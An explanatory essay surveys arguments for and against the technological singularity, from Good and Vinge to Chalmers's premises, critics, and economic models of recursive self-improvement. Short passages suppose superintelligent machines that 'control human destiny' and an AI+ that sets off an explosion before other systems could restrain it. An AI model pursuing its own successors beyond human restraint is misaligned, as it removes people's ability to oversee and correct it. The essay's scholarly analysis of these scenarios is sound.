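# The technological singularity: arguments for and against, with a separate question on AI, language and culture

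## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history, brought on by machines that are good at improving machines. Better machines would do more of the work of building even better ones, progress would speed up, and at some point the world would change faster than people could follow. The singularity thesis is the claim that self-reinforcing technical progress will in fact bring a rapid, lasting acceleration and a break with everything before it. People have discussed versions of the idea since the 1950s, often using the word "singularity" to mean different things.

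AI's effects on how people write and speak, on the survival of small languages and on the variety of cultures are a separate question. That question has its own evidence, and answering it doesn't require a view on the singularity.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word comes from a memoir of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design the early electronic computers, written by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a single sentence in a long memoir, with no supporting argument and no mention of intelligent machines. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a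 point near which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches no value, not even infinity. Ulam did not say whether von Neumann meant the phrase that precisely.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction.

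The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge first used "singularity" for this idea in a 1983 opinion article, as the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010), and developed it ten years later for a NASA symposium. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said it would be surprising if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

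The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience with the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that human life is irreversibly different afterwards. Kurzweil argues mainly from long-run trends in technology and expects its growth to look almost vertical before the middle of this century. He also expects people to merge with their machines, whereas Vinge feared that the machines would leave people behind.

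### Four senses of the word

By 2007 these meanings had become confused with one another. In an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

Kurzweil's school is about accelerating change. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the next few decades. Its strong claim is that technological progress follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict when advances will arrive, including human-level AI. The school gives machine intelligence no special role and treats it as one more milestone on the curve.

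For Vinge, the singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The image comes from black holes, whose event horizon hides everything inside it from outside observers. Vinge first noticed the problem among science fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate honestly. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict a mind cleverer than their own. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. The example also shows a limit to the claim, because a weak player who could not have guessed Deep Blue's moves could still have guessed, quite safely, who would win.

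"Singularity" can mean an intelligence explosion, a sense that comes from Good and that Yudkowsky himself uses. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In his strong version, Yudkowsky compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Intelligence need not rise along a smooth curve. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as the core meaning of "singularity", and most of the philosophical argument has been about it.

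Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three ideas together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If Vinge's strong claim is right, nobody can make that forecast. If the strong version of the explosion is right, progress will be far faster than forecast, because the new minds would not work at a human pace.

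In a fourth, mathematical sense, a singularity is a point in time at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. Chalmers gives a simple example. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years.

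This is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, because energy, if nothing else, would run out. An infinity in a model is best read as a sign that the model will stop being accurate before the date it gives. The philosopher David Thorstad gives an example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The growth had been real, but it slowed.

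None of the writers above relies on growth becoming infinite. Kurzweil says explicitly that the growth rates stay finite. Vinge (2005) explained in a talk that he chose the word for its mathematical sense of a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The objection that nothing physical can grow to infinity is therefore correct, but it doesn't affect the other three senses.

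### A quantity, its growth and a break

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays, Eden, Moor and colleagues asked economists, computer scientists, philosophers and others what exactly people claim when they predict a singularity. The answers differed on its causes, its timescale, and even whether it was an event or a period, but they all involved acceleration and discontinuity. Thorstad uses these common features to define a singularity hypothesis in three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history. Each part can be specified independently, and the hypothesis changes a good deal depending on how.

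Definitions of the singularity differ in which quantity is supposed to grow. Eden and colleagues found authors using computations per second per dollar, economic growth, the total output of goods and services, and the density of energy flow. Thorstad uses the general intelligence of artificial agents. Computations per dollar are easy to measure and have certainly grown, but they can grow for decades without causing a break in history. An explosion of general intelligence plainly would matter, but general intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what "doubled" would mean.

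"Accelerating" is slippery too. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so the yearly amount rises while the percentage stays put. Hyperbolic growth, the kind that runs to infinity at a fixed date, has a rising percentage as well. Thorstad asks how long each would take to make something a thousand times greater:

- Exponential growth of 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years.
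- Doubling every two years would take twenty.
- In a hyperbolic model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold at 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

The first two are both "exponential", but only one would be surprising. How long the growth lasts matters as much as its shape, because the thesis depends on fast growth continuing, and many things grow exponentially for a while and then level off.

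Accounts of the singularity differ on how large the break would be and how fast it would happen. Chalmers calls a machine superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The futurist Alvin Toffler, whom Eden and colleagues count among the forerunners, described in 1970 a shift from factory society to knowledge society that would be bigger than the industrial revolution but spread over years. Someone could accept everything Toffler says and still reject Good's account. Vinge distinguishes a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might still dispute afterwards when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning.

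Thorstad argues against the most demanding version of the singularity, in which the general intelligence of machines grows exponentially or hyperbolically for a sustained period, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny. He separates this from weaker economic claims, which he thinks are contentious but worth taking seriously. Refuting the strong version would therefore not refute those weaker claims.

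### How present AI is made

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that people would teach it rather as they teach a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. This describes fairly well how AI developers now work.

The leading AI systems are built around language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training means finding good values for the adjustable numbers.

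Most of the training text is used in the first stage, pretraining. The network works through an enormous collection of writing and computer code, predicting each next piece. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts all the network's numbers to make the right answers more probable. Researchers call the measure of error the "loss". Grammar, facts and some understanding of how a proof or a program fits together all help to predict the next word, so a network that keeps lowering its loss ends up learning a good deal of each.

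A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks, so developers train it further. They use examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks are quick to run and leave little room for dispute, so reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming, where answers can often be checked this way. AI researchers also spend much of their time programming, which is one reason the old idea of a self-improvement loop now looks like a practical matter.

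All this requires compute, the computing power of large numbers of specialised chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of it: training compute produces the model, inference compute runs the finished model, and experimental compute lets researchers test ideas for the next one. A shortage of any of the three could slow progress.

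Developers can make a better model by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. The second is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their simplest measure uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between then and 2026, better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. This figure is rough; a fuller measure would include useful abilities as well as loss, and would account for methods that help only at large scale.

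### From a feedback loop to an explosion

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI can help find better algorithms. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term differently. Some apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, which Cunningham and colleagues point out would cover almost everything since the dawn of humanity. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the subject into four narrower terms.

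A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. An AI system that writes code for training its successor is in one. Most technologies are in feedback loops, and AI has been in them for a long time, so you can infer very little from a loop about how fast AI will improve.

Research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Even then, companies might still employ human researchers because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

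Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. Here there is a precise test. Hold those inputs fixed, let algorithmic efficiency double, and see what happens to the amount of improvement per year:

| Yearly improvement after efficiency doubles | Percentage growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
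| 1.4 times as large | falls by about 30% | progress fizzles out |
| 2 times as large | stays the same | steady exponential growth |
| 2.3 times as large | rises by about 15% | self-sustaining acceleration |

Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. The three rows correspond to elasticities of about 0.5, 1 and 1.2, and acceleration sustains itself only when the elasticity is above 1.

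The last term is "intelligence explosion", which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Good used the term much more loosely, to mean a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence as each generation of machines designs a better one, and that remains the common meaning. "Mathematical singularity" is a clearer name for the stricter definition.

It is easy to assume that one of these four implies the next, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good did this when he wrote that once a machine could design better machines there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. AI could match every human researcher and still find each discovery harder than the last, in which case growth would fade. Acceleration could also, in principle, become self-sustaining while people still did part of the work, because its definition holds the number of human researchers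 constant rather than setting it to zero.

Acceleration need not lead to infinite efficiency either. If the elasticity stayed at 1.2 for ever, each doubling of efficiency would take about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would be complete in under eight years. But Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the elasticity to stay constant. A scarce input such as data or experimental compute could pull it back below 1 before then, and the acceleration would no longer sustain itself.

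## The intelligence explosion argument, premise by premise

Good's case for an intelligence explosion turns on one claim, which Chalmers quotes: "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". The argument looks less secure when you number the steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
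3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Each better designer finds a further improvement, large enough to keep the process going.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Steps 1 to 4 lead to only one better machine, and the explosion depends on step 5, which Good never states. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good assumed machines could repeat the design process. Even repetition isn't enough, because the gains can fizzle out. In the abstract of his own paper, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but he asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", which leaves step 5 without any support.

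### Chalmers's version

In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to pick a premise to reject. He begins with three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is superintelligence, as far above the ablest human as that human is above a mouse.

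The argument then runs:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these generous limits because earlier forecasters had been much bolder. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

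A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war would be a defeater, as would a decision not to create such systems. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because the conclusion would then be nearly true by definition.

### Can people build human-level AI?

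Chalmers offers two arguments for equivalence. One relies on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's inner workings close enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaves as a human brain does would be AI. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentators, Chalmers allowed a century for simulating cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings, though he admitted that these estimates were not science.

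The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that computers could match human skill. *The myth of artificial intelligence and why it persists* (2023), on the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy, summarises the argument that some human thinking is intuitive know-how, sensitive to context and not based on rules or inference, and that digital computers cannot do it. Chalmers replies that AI need not follow rules. The brain may produce know-how mechanically, through networks of simple units, and people can build such networks too. The way AI has developed since then supports him, since nobody writes the rules of grammar into a language model. Someone who still insists that no digital system could have know-how, whatever its design, would have to explain why a simulation of the mechanism behind human skill would fail to act skilfully, and repeating that skill is more than rule-following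 would not explain this.

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose started instead from Gödel's theorem, which implies that no consistent set of formal rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. They concluded that the human mind is not an ordinary computer program. But Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could use the same processes in an artificial system. A critic could go further and deny that the brain is a mechanism at all. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

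John Searle had a different worry, that a machine might do everything a person does and still not think. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces answers as good as a native speaker's. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property that makes thoughts be about something. He still accepted that machines can think. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) counted humans as biological machines and allowed that a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible.

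Even if Searle is right that running a program is not enough for understanding, this does not affect the explosion argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces and would produce in other circumstances. If a system designs a better chip without understanding anything, its successor will run on that chip just as well.

Searle returned to the subject in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He conceded that behaviour is enough for flying planes or winning at chess, but argued that a machine without consciousness could have no real malice towards us. Hibbard (2014) replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that the danger of AI lies in what it does, whether or not it is conscious. Searle's point about malice does not weaken the explosion argument, because I. J. Good's machines don't need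 malice to design better machines.

Other critics say that AI lacks something human intelligence depends on. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) stresses that people learn continuously by acting in the world with their bodies, and that their goals come from needs such as food, sleep and company. Several of the 2012 commentators had raised similar doubts about understanding, embodiment and culture. Chalmers answered that if these things are crucial, people can build them in. They could give AI a robot body and place it among other intelligent systems, or they could simulate a brain together with its surroundings. Simulating the surroundings would take more computing power but wouldn't change the argument.

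Chalmers's other argument for equivalence is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again* used this argument against the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who had accused Chalmers of merely extrapolating from the growth of computing power. The accusation was unfair, but the evolutionary argument has a weakness. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in their commentary that intelligence might be extraordinarily hard to evolve. Even if it appeared on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking the question would be living on that planet, so our own existence tells us little about how hard intelligence was to evolve. Octopus intelligence, which evolved separately from ours, is better evidence that it was not so hard, though Shulman and Bostrom don't think it settles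 the question.

This objection, along with a worry that evolution's history was too complex to imitate, led Chalmers to make the evolutionary argument secondary and rest equivalence mainly on emulation.

Some people say that human-level AI has already arrived. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that much of their case rests on benchmarks, which test particular abilities under controlled conditions. Someone could agree with Marcus that AI has not yet reached equivalence and still accept that it will. Chalmers noted that even a system well below human level overall could start the explosion if it were good enough at designing better systems, although he thought it unclear whether such systems would exist.

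### Could people go beyond human level?

Computer products soon become obsolete because people make better ones, and Chalmers expects the same of AI. His extension premise depends on people creating AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children.

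Nor is brain emulation, because past a certain point a more accurate emulation is only more like the original brain. Emulation is now the main support for equivalence, the claim that people could reach human level, but it does not show that they could pass it. Chalmers answers that emulations would help to find another method. Researchers could run them on fast hardware or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how intelligence works. I think this is a reasonable guess about what would happen over several decades, but it adds a step to the argument.

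Present training methods come much closer to being extendible. Developers can train a model with more compute, improve the algorithm, or add more reinforcement learning, and each has produced more capable models. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks also has no obvious ceiling at human level, because the model is rewarded for any proof or program that passes the check, even if no person could have thought of it.

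The word "easily" is more doubtful. Researchers describe the returns to training with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. Thorstad notes that these are power laws, in which each further cut of the same percentage in error requires multiplying the inputs again. If ten times the compute cuts the error by 10 per cent, the next 10 per cent will take another tenfold increase. That would be a serious problem if the method had to keep improving for ever, but it only has to take AI from the level of an average human to just beyond the ablest one. Chalmers told the computer scientist Drew McDermott, one of his critics, that a small, finite amount of extendibility was enough. By that standard present methods look extendible, provided the returns last until AI is past the ablest human.

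The University of Sydney article raises another doubt. A language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, and making it smarter takes a new training run, which humans start, with human-curated data and tens of thousands of chips. This doesn't undermine extension, since people can do the extending. It matters more for amplification, where AI has to take over the design work. Even there, a model doesn't need to alter itself while running, because Good's machines improve by building successors, and a new training run is one way to do that.

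Extension would also fail if humans were already at or near the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached that limit. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he says that the hundred billion or so human minds so far occupy "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. This makes a limit near human level unlikely, but it doesn't show how hard the rest of the space is to reach.

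### Would the improvements keep coming?

The amplification premise is Good's argument again, with step 5 made explicit. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ in intelligence by at least δ. If every system in the series produces the next one, and enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, there will be AI++. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times, so that enough steps are sure to reach it. This assumes a suitable measure of intelligence, which is open to dispute.

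The argument therefore depends on whether each system can produce the next. Chalmers thinks it can because of the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a designer that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor can make a system that is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one its predecessor could have made.

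Small changes in this assumption greatly change the outcome. The table shows three possible series, each starting with a score of 100 and an improvement of 10 per cent. In the first, the improvement stays at 10 per cent in every generation. In the second, Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, it halves each time. In the third, it shrinks more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original 10 per cent.

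| Generation | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 156 |

With constant improvements, the score passes a hundred times its starting value at generation 49. With halving improvements, it never reaches 122. Every machine in that series is better than the one that built it, as Good imagined, but there is still no explosion. The last series has no upper limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double.

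McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements can converge. Chalmers replied that his definitions already rule this out, because every step has to be at least δ. He is right about the logic, but this moves the problem to the premise that there will always be a next AIₙ₊₁. If improvements shrink below δ, no system qualifies as the next one, and the premise is false.

Chalmers supports proportionality by arguing that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a next increase of much more than 10 per cent. His evidence is that a relatively small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average human, who designed nothing of importance.

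Thorstad considers this far too little evidence. It is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and sceptics can accept that improvements came quickly then. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. It is also unclear whether the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or whether Turing's machines could design anything at all. These criticisms seem right. They leave Chalmers with very little evidence that proportionality holds over a long series of generations, though they don't show that it is false.

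According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's original idea of recursive self-improvement required a system to increase its capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. A successor that answers medical questions 10 per cent better but is no better at AI research would end the series.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reserves the word "explosion" for acceleration that sustains itself however far technology advances. Chalmers's argument requires less. If each of 49 generations improved on the last by 10 per cent and improvement then stopped, the result would still be AI++ on his suggested measure. He says that proportionality need not hold to infinity, or for every kind of system. Someone can therefore doubt that acceleration would sustain itself indefinitely and still expect superintelligence.

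### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers distinguishes obstacles that would make his premises false from defeaters, which would stop the explosion even if people and machines had the capacity for it. He calls the main group of obstacles structural. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, humans might be unable to create anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish as in the table. He considers diminishing returns the most serious of these.

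An explosion might also occur in an ability that turns out not to matter much. AI could become ever better at programming without becoming better at science or at making peace. According to The Brains Blog, Ned Block suggested at a seminar on the paper that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are correlated for an explosion to be interesting, but he considers this an open question.

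Defeaters can be situational or motivational. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of resources. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature slow or stop because they run short of a resource such as energy, though he expects enough energy for many generations of AI+.

Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, which is rather convenient for his argument. If AI+ arrived but progress then stalled for lack of chips, most people would say the prediction had failed, whereas Chalmers could say that a defeater had intervened. He concedes in a footnote that the line is blurry, since a lack of resources might also mean that the capacity was never there. Counting more shortages as defeaters makes his conclusion safer but less informative about what will happen.

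Motivational defeaters are cases where people or machines choose not to go ahead. Governments might ban the research, or AI+ systems might decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they saw that successors would not be in their interests. Ord lists measures that would count as active prevention if strict enough, including monthly limits on capability increases, enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but he doubts that prevention would work indefinitely. When he discussed prevention at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not block AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent successors could also set off the explosion if it came before any other AI+ that might restrain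 it.

### What the commentators changed

By Chalmers's rough count, seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical and four wholeheartedly in favour. Only three of the seven sceptics, McDermott, Selmer Bringsjord and Arkady Plotnitsky, engaged with his arguments in detail. He made one substantial change to his case, demoting the evolutionary argument.

Bringsjord made the most ambitious objection, arguing that AI could never lead to AI++ because ordinary computers can never create a machine that computes what no ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that superintelligence doesn't require a new class of computation. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein might all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it.

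Igor Aleksander thought people would need complete knowledge of their own psychology before they could design anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers replied that emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning all avoid this requirement. The success of language models has since strengthened his reply, because developers train them without anything like a complete theory of human thought.

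The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence is rising anyway. IQ scores had been going up by about three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that this would add 90 points in three centuries, perhaps enough to reach AI+ but far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

To Chalmers's mild disappointment, none of the 26 examined the proportionality thesis, although he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. The best test of it came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who noticed that Good's reasoning seems to work just as well for education. A superteacher would be someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, yet nobody expects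 one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains will eventually set a limit. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that AI designers can change the brain as well as the lessons.

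## What is supposed to grow: intelligence, speed, efficiency or numbers

Chalmers's argument needs each machine to be cleverer than the one before, but AI can improve in other ways. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of a model that does AI research about as well as a good human researcher, and about as fast. Four different things could now grow:

- Intelligence: the model solves problems that it could not have solved before, however long it had.
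- Speed: each copy thinks faster.
- Efficiency: each copy needs less compute for the same work.
- Numbers: more copies work at once.

Speed, efficiency and numbers are closely linked. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a model and finds a way to halve the compute each one needs, the same chips can run 20,000 copies, or 10,000 copies at up to twice the speed, but the copies are no more intelligent. Cheaper training can lead to greater intelligence, because the company can put the savings into a larger and more capable model.

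### Speed against intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) separates speed from intelligence by imagining a society of software people living in a simulated world. If the computer runs twice as fast, their thoughts and surroundings speed up together, so the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Any number of further speedups would not make anyone inside more intelligent. People outside would soon find the simulated society too fast to follow, and eventually too fast even to record. There would be a speed explosion, but Hutter doubts that anyone, inside or out, would observe an intelligence explosion.

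Speeding up only the thinker helps more, because it has longer to consider each observation and so should make better decisions. But it gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information. This matters in AI research, which relies on experiments. For a model that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, waiting a week for a training run is like a person waiting nearly two years.

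The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues more bluntly that a dog, however fast it thinks, will never beat a decent human at chess. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this among the objections to the singularity. A chess program, however, plays better when it has time to look further ahead. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms also improve with more computing, but that most level off before reaching the best answer on realistic, complex problems. More speed can therefore make a program somewhat more intelligent, up to a limit that depends on the program.

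### A million copies or one better mind

For some problems, a large number of competent researchers is a good substitute for a brilliant one. Suppose a competent researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a certain proof within a month. If a million such researchers work independently, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 22,000. A computer could check their attempts and pick out a correct one.

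Running many copies of a model helps less with other problems. The copies share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so their attempts are not independent. If no automatic check exists, someone has to recognise the good idea among a million others. And if the idea is beyond the model, adding more copies will not produce it.

A far cleverer mind would need fewer attempts. That is especially useful when each attempt is an experiment that takes a lot of computing power, since a million copies could think of experiments much faster than the company's chips could run them. But a lot of AI research consists of writing code, fixing it and trying small variations, and a single mind would be a poor replacement for a million competent workers at those tasks.

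Hutter considers a society that uses all its extra computing power to add individuals. Each individual's intelligence stays bounded, though a larger society may invent more per year. It might even count as a single, more intelligent organism, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

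### What the economic models describe

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement come from the economics of growth, and they deal with labour. Their key step, as Ord explains, is an equation for the amount of AI labour:

AI labour = compute × efficiency

In these models, better algorithms raise efficiency, which supplies more AI labour, which finds better algorithms. The models avoid having to measure intelligence, but Ord points out that they describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and that nobody using them has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. He treats their results as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful.

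Hutter thought an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms. In the economic models, an explosion is possible with fixed computing power. These claims are compatible because the explosion in the models is one of labour.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to how the usual models add up labour. They imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

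The tasks depend on one another, so the ones AI cannot do hold back the rest. You can use the paper's formula and its estimate of how well one task can make up for another to work out how far unlimited AI labour could raise research capacity. The limit is about 6 times what human researchers manage alone if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90 per cent, and greater efficiency cannot raise either limit.

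Greater capability alone can raise research capacity only so far. If AI could do every task, but the available chips supplied only as much labour as the existing human staff, research capacity would double and then rise no further until efficiency improved. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both capability and efficiency to grow fast enough, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the paper's simulations.

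This is a real improvement, but it doesn't fill the gap Ord identified. The paper defines capability as the share of existing research tasks that AI can do, so it can't exceed 100 per cent. On a task AI can already do, the equations treat one brilliant idea and a large quantity of ordinary work as the same thing. Neither kind of model includes Good's ultraintelligent machine.

### The objection that intelligence is not one thing

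Pigliucci complains that it is hard to say intelligence will explode if nobody can say what it is. The AI researcher François Chollet took this further in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that intelligence is always specialised. A human brain suits a human body and a human life, and would probably do badly in the body of an octopus. It also needs a human upbringing, and most of what an adult can do depends on language, books and tools that other people made. Chollet pointed out that most people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve exceptional things, which suggested to him that circumstances limit what a brain can do. If so, improving the brain alone would soon stop helping.

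Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and Shane Legg turned this into a score between 0 and 1, which is an agent's expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. The definition is general and isn't tied to a human body or culture. But nobody can calculate the score for a real system, so it can't be used to measure progress.

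The definition also gives some support to the idea that intelligence has an upper limit. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score, and although no computer could run it, real systems could get ever closer to it. Hutter compares this with chess, where perfect play exists but would take far too much computation to find. A ceiling would rule out infinite intelligence, but it would prevent an explosion only if people were already near the top. Hutter doubts that they are but cannot exclude it. He adds that a tiny difference in score might still decide which of two very advanced agents wins.

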